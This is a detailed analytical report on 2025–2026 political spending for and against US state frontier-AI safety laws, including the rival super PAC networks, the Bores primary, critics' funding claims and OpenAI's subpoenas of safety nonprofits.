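The industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have each given it $25 million, according to Gage, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given another $25 million. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) also names Ron Conway as an original backer. Conway, an investor and Newsom donor, apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The network wants one federal law to replace state AI laws. It supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. By April 2026, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

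Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future a few months after that group was formed. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million. Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that this would be enough to counter a richer rival, because each extra dollar of political spending buys less than the one before. Public First copied its rival's structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Its parent is the 501(c)(4) Public First Action.

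Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million after June. The nonprofit had reported raising $80 million by June, so its total must now be more than $100 million, with at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that nobody use the money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and its advertising about legislation, the group can put more of its other donors' money into elections. Advertising about legislation can also help a politician. Public First Action's first advertisement, in Tennessee, promoted two bills associated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). One of them would have written into law President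 Trump's call for a national AI framework, an odd choice for a network that many people saw as the defender of state laws.

Public filings show roughly who paid for the election work. In October, Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, listed $12.9 million in receipts for the network's three super PACs. About $8.6 million came from the parent nonprofit, $3.2 million from six Anthropic employees (including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei) and $1.2 million from other donors. The list omits nearly $10 million that the parent gave Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. When that money is included, the parent supplied about four-fifths of the total and Anthropic's employees about one-seventh.

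If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, most of the network's election money came from people whose names are not public. Some of them may also fund the safety groups. But a charitable foundation could not legally have paid for this work, and the tracker lists none of the foundations that support Encode or the Center for AI Safety. Almost no money can therefore be traced from established safety funders to Public First's campaigns.

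Trackers can also make employees' gifts look like company money. White's lists the six employees' gifts under "Anthropic PBC", and Transformer's *About This Tracker* says its database also groups donors by employer. Analysts mainly worried about corporate money go further and count Anthropic with its opponents. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the election. That total is a fair measure of the industry's wealth, but it combines money for and against regulation.

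### The smaller committees

Several other committees also supported regulation, for different reasons.

You Can Push Back was the project of Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. It spent nearly $2 million on Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). It spent another $977,000 on Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat, for a total of about $3 million. This is the clearest case of a wealthy individual paying for pro-safety election work. Dream NYC drew support from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

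Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked candidates the industry favored. AI industry workers and two unions of teachers and academics funded Guardrails Alliance, and a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage classes both as populist because they object mainly to who controls AI. Their supporters had many reasons to oppose technology companies that were unrelated to biological weapons or models escaping control.

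### Which side spent more

Gage, using Transformer's tracker, put spending up to November 6 at $44.4 million for all the pro-safety and populist committees and $27.9 million for the industry network. The industry figure is probably too low.

PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which used federal filings up to November 11, found that Leading the Future's committees had spent $36.0 million, with $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. The $27.9 million in Gage's comparison therefore appears to include only spending in support of candidates. Other reports also suggest a higher total. Transformer's tracker showed $22 million from the industry's side in June, and Leading the Future then spent about $10 million more on the general election. Those two sums alone come to about $32 million.

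On the corrected figure, the pro-safety side outspent Leading the Future by about 23%, not 59%. The true gap could be larger if the $44.4 million also omits some opposition spending, in which the populist committees specialised. The comparison also depends on which committees are counted. Public First's committees alone spent $26.8 million, about three-quarters of Leading the Future's total, so the pro-safety side's lead came from Larsen, the unions and the other donors to smaller committees.

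All these counts come from the notices that committees file as they spend. Their full post-election reports were due on December 3 and may change the totals slightly.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan where the winner of the June 23 Democratic primary was very likely to take the seat. Bores entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future named him as its first target the next month. One early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First and its allies then defended him.

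Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 35.0% to 39.1%. Published figures for the spending range from $13 million to $27 million, largely because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $13.2 million | Public First's support for Bores, in Citation Needed's October count |
| $15.0 million | The same support, in PaidForPolitics' November count |
| $19.26 million | All pro-safety committees' support for Bores |
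| $8.15 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores |
| $21.3 million | The two networks' spending for and against Bores, according to Sledge |
| About $27 million | All AI committees' spending for and against Bores |

Sledge's figure is almost exactly the sum of the $13.2 million and the $8.15 million. The $27 million also includes the committees outside Public First, such as Larsen's. The $13.2 million and $15.0 million figures probably differ because the trackers had processed different filings. On the eve of the primary, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million on both sides of the race, a figure that is easy to confuse with Public First's total.

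*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) treated the race as a fight between the two companies. That simplifies the funding, since Anthropic had barred its own gifts from being used in elections and its employees supplied only part of the remaining money.

The pro-safety committees outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed about $10 million in support of Lasher. This brought outside spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19.26 million for Bores. Bloomberg's contribution offset much of what the pro-safety committees spent, but it can't usefully be counted as industry money, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

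The result is a poor test of whether voters punish politicians for regulating AI, because two of the law's supporters finished first and second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take instructions from either, and he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores.

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, since being attacked by billionaires is good publicity in a Democratic primary. But Bores also received more than $19 million in supportive spending over the same months, and the polls cannot separate its effect from that of the backlash. Encode had endorsed Bores's bill,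 so Calvin also had reason to describe the defeat favourably.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had fought both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it could not. He thought both networks were mainly signaling to other politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that it would attack those who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First that it would support those who led such efforts.

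Leading the Future attacked the bill's lead sponsor but not its co-sponsor. A state legislator could conclude that voting for or co-sponsoring a frontier AI bill seems fairly safe, but that leading one could bring $8 million in hostile advertising and an even larger sum in support.

### What happened in November

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it to support or oppose Bores. They were much more cautious afterwards, and in late October Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

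The table shows their involvement in seven races that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) treated as competitive. The amounts include some primary spending.

| Race | Network | Candidate it favoured | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8th district | Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $600,000 against the incumbent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $263,000 | Won |
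| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (Republican) | $2.3 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
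| Arizona 1st district | Leading the Future | Jay Feely (Republican) | $616,000 | Lost |

Candidates backed by Public First, on the safety side, won two of three races, while those backed by Leading the Future lost all four. Party explains these results better than committee support does, since five of the six Republicans lost and the only Democrat won.

Public First's other candidates followed the same pattern. Gage lists four Democrats the group supported, all of whom won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a San Francisco seat in Congress. Of the five Republicans listed, only Ricketts won. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed, beat Republican Scott Singer, whom Public First backed. If support for AI regulation had decided these races, Singer should have had the advantage.

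Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), won control of Congress. In a year like that, a committee's success depends heavily on which party it supports. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated the share of each group's general-election spending that backed winners. The shares were 100% and 91% for the two largest Democratic committees, and 3% and 4% for the Republicans' main Senate and House committees, on more than $560 million of spending. These shares are poor evidence of how well each committee's advertising worked.

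The populist committees had the most impressive record. All 11 of their targets lost, though this counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both committees targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, and a national swing to the Democrats could explain their defeats. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is very little evidence that the committees made a difference.

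#### Why win rates mislead

A committee can also raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed how large this effect was for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for Leading the Future. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

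Leading the Future also put most of its general election spending, roughly $10 million in total, into safe seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its early primary wins were not much more informative. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out that two of its Texas candidates won outright, in a state that requires a run-off unless someone gets more than half the vote. The network had spent more than $1.2 million on those two races, which were never close. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win may still buy goodwill, but it does not change who holds the seat.

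PaidForPolitics reported that 77% of the general-election money from Public First's committees had backed winners, compared with 69% for Leading the Future's. Public First's figure covers only $1.1 million, and the Colorado race could account for more than half of that. A different result in one race would have given Public First the lower percentage.

It is also unclear whether voters were judging these candidates on AI safety. AI committees often ran advertisements that did not mention AI, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in that state's primaries. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. A voter angry about electricity bills may want tougher treatment of AI companies without having an opinion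 on safety frameworks or audits.

### The bills came before the money

The strongest argument against crediting election money with the state laws is the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | Encode launches a small California PAC |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future and Meta's California super PAC launch |
| September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it |
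| Late 2025 | Public First launches |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| December 24, 2025 | Public First Action makes the earliest transfer on the tracker's list, $50,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its first gift and Public First begins advertising |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 |

Public First did not exist when legislators voted on the RAISE Act or SB 53, so its spending cannot explain either vote. Jenkins mentioned only one pro-safety committee in September 2025, Encode's, which had about $120,000, mostly from individuals. Leading the Future had commitments of more than 800 times as much, so Encode's committee would have done little to reassure a California legislator worried about the industry.

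Leading the Future had named California as one of the first four states where it would operate, and Meta had just created a super PAC for the state. The Assembly still passed SB 53, 59–7. The threat of industry spending may have made Wiener and the legislature's leaders more willing to weaken the bill that month, but it did not stop them from passing it. Legislators voted for the law without any protection from pro-safety committees, so evidently many of them did not need it.

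Kovacevich suggested that the influence ran in the opposite direction, telling Rogelberg that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not tried to advance state AI laws. Carson and Stewart then created Public First to oppose Leading the Future. On this account, success in the statehouses led to the election spending on both sides. Kovacevich works for a trade group that opposed the laws, and he probably gives Anthropic too much credit for bills that Wiener and Bores had started themselves, but the dates fit his general point.

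New York Governor Kathy Hochul is a harder case, because Public First had launched by the time she signed the RAISE Act. There is only weak evidence that Leading the Future frightened her into rewriting the bill. If it did, pro-safety election money would have been most useful then, and Public First had barely begun to raise it.

Both networks were already spending heavily on Bores's race when Illinois voted on SB 315, so Public First could have reassured some legislators there. But the House vote was unanimous, so it is unlikely that many members felt they were taking a risk.

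### Did either network move state legislators?

Public First was active in all three Republican-led states where frontier AI bills failed in 2026. It began its Tennessee advertisement on February 12, the day the White House sent its memo against Utah's HB 286. Its Republican arm started advertising for Ricketts in Nebraska that week, and it eventually spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah congresswoman. This money supported members of Congress, who had no vote on the state bills. It may have made AI safety look more respectable to Republicans, but state legislative leaders and the White House blocked the bills.

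The industry's committees paid more attention to state politics. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The Texas Tribune found that a Meta-backed committee spent about $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. Another Meta committee spent money on Illinois's primaries. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, according to WYSU. A friendly governor could help the network more than many friendly legislators, since one governor's veto stopped SB 1047.

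According to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026), Leading the Future announced its first endorsements for state legislatures in April, all for Republicans. The network endorsed Daniel Perez, the Florida speaker who refused to take up Governor DeSantis's AI bill. The endorsement might encourage other speakers to do the same, but it is not evidence that the network changed Perez's mind, because he said he shared the White House's view.

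Leading the Future, the industry network, also endorsed Utah state senator Dan McCay. His race is a better test because his opponent, Doug Fiefia, wrote HB 286, a frontier AI bill. Fiefia made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money an issue in his campaign and beat McCay easily in the June primary. The endorsement may have come with little money, however, and Utah voters had other reasons to choose between the two men. Fiefia does not seem to have needed a large pro-safety committee either. The only contribution from a safety group that the Washington Examiner reported was $10,000 from Encode.

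Of the other two legislators best known for frontier AI bills, Wiener won his seat in Congress and Bores lost to a colleague who had supported the same law. Leading the Future's federal committees spent $8.2 million opposing candidates during the election, nearly all of it against Bores. Legislators considering a similar bill might reasonably conclude that the network could not, or would not, punish everyone who regulated AI, but they might also remember that the one person it did punish lost. Any conclusion would rest on very few cases.

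The pro-safety committees' largest offer to these legislators was help running for Congress. That could encourage ambitious legislators to lead frontier AI bills, since doing so now attracts national donors, but it also takes experienced people out of the statehouses. Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and negotiated with the companies over each. Whoever takes up AI in Sacramento after him will probably rely more on outside experts. But Fiefia will stay in the Utah legislature, and he told Axios that he would keep working on AI there.

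The industry has not given up on elections, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. The legislative sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first since state legislators saw both networks compete in a full election. If more legislators agree to lead frontier AI bills, particularly in states where Public First spent heavily, that would be much stronger evidence of the protective effect its founders promised than any of the November results.

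## How opponents used the funding against the bills

Opponents attacked the donors behind SB 1047 in 2024, mostly in blog posts and on social media. From the summer of 2025, more powerful critics joined in. OpenAI used its court case with Elon Musk to demand the names of Encode's funders, a White House adviser blamed wealthy donors for the public's distrust of AI, and conservative outlets linked Republican bills to liberal money. These critics got many facts about the groups' staff and donors right, but their largest figures are almost useless for estimating how much was spent on a state bill.

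### The claim that donors manufactured public concern

In November 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had created the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange).

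Sacks argued that the money had changed opinion, citing polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways that affect attitudes to technology, so the gap can't show how much the donors' money changed opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires worry about human extinction. The coalitions behind the state bills support his claim, since the actors who backed SB 1047 feared for their jobs and the parents who backed the RAISE Act feared for their children. If donors had manufactured these concerns, the actors and parents would probably have talked more about extinction.

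The critics have a better example in Tennessee. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which the Washington Examiner described as based in Washington and San Francisco, campaigned there as Tennesseans for AI Safety and promoted a poll they had commissioned. The name misleadingly suggested a local movement, but there may still have been local support. The best way to check is with a poll commissioned by someone else.

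The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah poll voters in the Beehive State want AI safeguards* found that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats in Utah supported states' right to regulate AI. The institute is a conservative think tank and, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), has been a fierce supporter of Trump. Only 30% of those polled agreed with a quotation from Sacks about cutting red tape to help American companies win, and 29% disagreed. The safety groups' own Utah poll had found 91% support in both parties for HB 286. The questions were different, but the institute's lower figures suggest that the groups' wording inflated support for their bill, and that most Utah voters would have wanted some state regulation anyway.

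### The claim that the rules serve Anthropic

Sacks also accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture". *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, repeats the charge. According to this argument, Anthropic promotes safety rules because they will hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

Anthropic did stand to gain from SB 53, which turned practices it already followed into legal duties for other large developers. But Scott Wiener outlined California's first bill in 2023, and Anthropic was at first sceptical and asked him to weaken the bill's enforcement. Self-interest may well explain why Anthropic later supported these laws, but it poorly explains where they came from. The smallest competitors also had little to fear, because all three state laws reserve their strictest duties for the largest developers.

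A more serious version of this charge concerns the philanthropists, because Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy have had financial links to Anthropic and OpenAI. The technology news site TNW pointed out that money for AI safety comes from the same handful of companies whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to the Bull Moose Project. A safety group that hopes for some of that money may hesitate to criticise Anthropic or propose a rule that would hurt it.

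Most of the pledged money has yet to arrive, so this conflict of interest does little to explain the laws passed in 2025. It could become important later, which is a good reason to examine who funds support for bills in 2027 and beyond.

Leading the Future, the industry's election network, raised the same suspicion in New York by presenting Alex Bores as the candidate of Anthropic and undisclosed donors. The part about undisclosed donors was fair, because most of the election money from Public First, the network that supported Bores, came through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. But the money cannot have bought Bores's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed months before Public First existed and which was the reason the donors chose him.

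### The claim that left-wing money steered Republican states

The Washington Examiner published the first detailed account of the safety groups' funding in Utah, then extended its coverage to Nebraska and Tennessee in April 2026. It used tax documents, lobbying registrations and staff members' work histories to show that two groups with liberal donors had promoted similar bills in all three states. Some of the evidence was trivial, such as the pronouns that Encode employees list on their LinkedIn profiles. But the Omidyar and Heising-Simons philanthropies did make the grants, and Encode did donate $10,000 to Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign.

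The articles quoted a conservative researcher, Mike Watson, who wrote in 2021 that "skepticism is warranted" when conservatives move left as liberal money reaches their institutions. This is a sensible rule for busy state legislators, because few of them can judge a technical AI bill themselves. They have to judge the people offering it, and a donor's politics are a clue to what a group may want later.

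The clue was less useful in Utah, where the groups' role was easier to see than the first article implied when it described them as "quietly stoking the flames". Fiefia's announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, included praise from Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project and Adam Billen of Encode. Legislators could therefore see from the start which groups supported the bill, though not who paid them.

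The groups answered that they work with both parties. Billen told the Washington Examiner that Encode had helped Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration pass a law against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project said that public support for its bills probably explained why so many elected officials approached it.

Some critics treated this conservative support as part of the deception. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, said the Secure AI Project had hired Greg Curtis, the former Republican speaker, to provide "Republican cover". The description is partly fair, since groups do hire lobbyists for their connections. But if every Republican who supports a bill counts as cover, Republican support can never be evidence against the claim of deception.

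Conservatives were divided. In March 2026 the Washington Examiner ran an opinion article urging conservatives to oppose the White House's campaign against the Utah bill. The writer shared the usual conservative suspicion of AI rules from "deep-blue states" but thought this bill was different.

### What the $1 billion and the $43 billion include

Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The groups on the map include university laboratories and blogs as well as advocacy organisations, and much of the money paid for research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, about a third of Weiss-Blatt's total. The total also includes gifts from Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed in 2022, before any of the disputed bills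 existed.

The Bull Moose Project reached its much larger figure of $43.7 billion by counting both the $5.9 billion its chosen donors had already given and the $37.8 billion they had promised. About 86% of the total was therefore promised money, which nobody could have spent on a state bill.

The $5.9 billion is also a poor guide because about two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is grants by Coefficient Giving, which funds many causes besides AI. Under its earlier name, for example, it gave about $5 million to housing groups in California. The $336 million for AI safety research equals about 9% of the $3.9 billion, although Coefficient Giving has also funded AI work outside research.

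The Bull Moose Project also counted more than $611 million in political donations and said that 99.8% went to Democrats. Although this split is strong evidence that the donors favor Democrats, it is weak evidence of their views on AI. One of the named donors, Reid Hoffman, opposed SB 1047, so his donations cannot sensibly count as part of a campaign for frontier AI laws.

The safety groups' known income is tiny by comparison.

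| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $43.7 billion | The Bull Moose Project's total, including pledges |
| $5.9 billion | The part of that total already given, for all purposes |
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt's total for work on existential risk from AI, including research |
| $336 million | Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch |
| $5.8 million | Known income of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project for 2024 and 2025 |

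The last figure combines the groups' known revenue and grants for 2024 with the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for them in 2025. It equals about 0.6% of Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion. It is certainly too low, because the groups had other donors, but even if unknown gifts were five times as large as the known ones, the total would be only about $35 million. The groups also spent some of this money on federal policy and left some unspent.

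Research grants can help a bill indirectly. Counting all of Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety as support for state bills would greatly overstate that support, but even then the known total would rise only to about $16 million. That is less than 2% of the smaller of the critics' two headline figures.

The people making these charges had funders too. The technology blog Pixel Envy noted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group overseen by Trump's former chief of staff. The New York Post's coverage of the Bull Moose Project's report quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining that Leading the Future runs the organisation. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered social media influencers deals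 such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about China's progress in AI. Build American AI was therefore in a weak position to complain about paid efforts to shape public opinion, although this does not make the Bull Moose Project's arithmetic wrong.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The subpoenas came from a lawsuit unrelated to state AI bills. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of harassment. Encode filed an amicus brief (an outsider's opinion offered to the court) that supported some of Musk's arguments.

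In early August 2025, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinner time. Encode was sponsoring SB 53, which was then before the California Assembly, and Wiener was about to make his final round of concessions.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits: the Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute. They ranged from the San Francisco Foundation, which makes its own grants, to the Midas Project, which had one employee and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

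#### What OpenAI asked for

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a harsh critic of the company's conduct, published the nine requests sent to Calvin. Five concerned possible links with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, or Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The other four were broader:

- the name of every Encode funder, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- everything about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
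- everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI";
- everything about Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid.

The SB 53 request is the hardest to connect with the lawsuit, because another request already covered any coordination between Encode and Musk in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI. Asking for all of Encode's SB 53 documents would mainly have added its messages with legislators, allies and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was partly a bill to protect whistleblowers, so some of those people may have had good reason to keep their names from the company. Field reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology received a similar request about SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

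#### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Encode had quickly sided with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said requests for "all" documents were standard wording, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI "did not oppose SB53". The company had registered no opposition, but it had asked Governor Newsom for exemptions that could have excused it from much of the bill.

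OpenAI had some reason to look for Musk's influence. Michael Page, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee who had joined several of the nonprofits in criticising the conversion, accepted that the company could seek evidence relevant to its claims against Musk, but objected that the requests went far beyond this. He said that Encode's amicus brief already included funding information, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs in the case. The groups shared an opposition to OpenAI's restructuring.

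Some of the evidence of a link to Musk was very thin. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The elderly couple who owned it said they had named the company after the street's former name and that Musk knew nothing about it.

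Encode told OpenAI that it received no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents. Calvin kept the story mostly quiet while legislators were considering SB 53. He told Goldman he had not wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". He published his account on October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill.

The criticism then spread inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career. He thought the company had good reasons to defend itself against Musk and join debates on bills like SB 53, but that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Kwon continued to defend the subpoenas.

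#### What the courts decided

The court grew wary of OpenAI's demands before the public knew much about them. In August a judge who had allowed the company to collect evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering because of how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a federal magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further evidence-gathering on Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta played in it.

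That ruling undercut several of the requests to Encode, but not the one about SB 53. No judge appears to have ruled on that request. Calvin said OpenAI never answered Encode's objection, and by October Kwon was saying that the evidence-gathering stage had closed. The lawsuit went to trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

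The subpoenas still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might be appropriate between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits.

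### Should safety groups name their donors?

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary made a better argument than Kwon did, saying the public should know who funds these organisations and whether their backers own shares in OpenAI's competitors. Legislators have good reason to ask the same questions, though the subpoenas were a clumsy way to get answers.

OpenAI's interest in a bill that would regulate it is obvious, but a safety group's influence depends on legislators believing that it has no financial interest in the outcome. If one of the group's large donors owned shares in Anthropic, a legislator might reasonably read its draft more carefully, especially the parts that Anthropic already complies with. This matters more for smaller and more expert groups, because legislators rely on their judgement in place of their own.

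The groups also ask companies for openness that the groups themselves do not practise. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored a transparency law while keeping its own donors private, and Encode publishes only a partial list of its donors.

Encode responds to criticism of its funding mainly by citing its policy of refusing money from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies. The policy addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot fully verify that Encode follows it without a complete list of donors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told reporters that the group wanted OpenAI's mission to succeed and that any suggestion of another motive was false. In its published replies to the Washington Examiner, the Secure AI Project stressed its bipartisan work and the popularity of its bills but did not explain why it keeps its donors private.

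Page's broader defence was that Americans have no general legal right to know who funds their critics. Courts have long protected the privacy of memberships and donations because people may stay silent if speaking exposes them to retaliation. OpenAI's conduct strengthened this argument, because a donor who saw a sheriff's deputy deliver a demand for every contributor's name would have a new reason to stay anonymous.

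The two kinds of disclosure also serve different purposes. SB 53 requires developers to describe the dangers of their products and how they address those dangers, but not to list their shareholders or publish their messages to legislators. A safety group can support such a law and keep some donors private without contradicting itself.

That defence works better for small donors than for large ones. A group could protect ordinary supporters while naming anyone who provides a large share of its budget and saying whether that person has a stake in an AI company. The Secure AI Project would gain the most from this, because critics now guess who funds it based on where its staff used to work.

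### Did the attacks work?

OpenAI's subpoenas did not stop California's SB 53, which Newsom signed less than two months after the company served them. They may have taken up some of Encode's time during the negotiations that weakened the bill, but the changes closely matched what trade groups had requested, and nobody has linked any of them to the subpoenas. Because Calvin waited to publicize the subpoenas, most of the coverage came after Newsom signed the bill, and much of it was bad for OpenAI.

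In Utah the funding stories came too late to explain why the bill stalled.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27 | A House committee approves HB 286 |
| Beginning of February | The bill stops moving in the House, according to KUER |
| February 12 | The White House sends its memo against the bill |
| After February 12 | The Washington Examiner publishes its first article on the groups' funding in Utah |
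| March 6 | The House files the bill with those that failed |
| April 22 | The Washington Examiner publishes its article on all three states |

The first article quoted the White House memo, so it must have appeared after the memo. It said that the groups' involvement had "so far gone unreported". The article may have made some Republicans less willing to revive the bill, but the House had already stopped work on it. By the time the April article appeared, Nebraska's legislature had killed its bill and Tennessee's Senate had sent its version back to committee.

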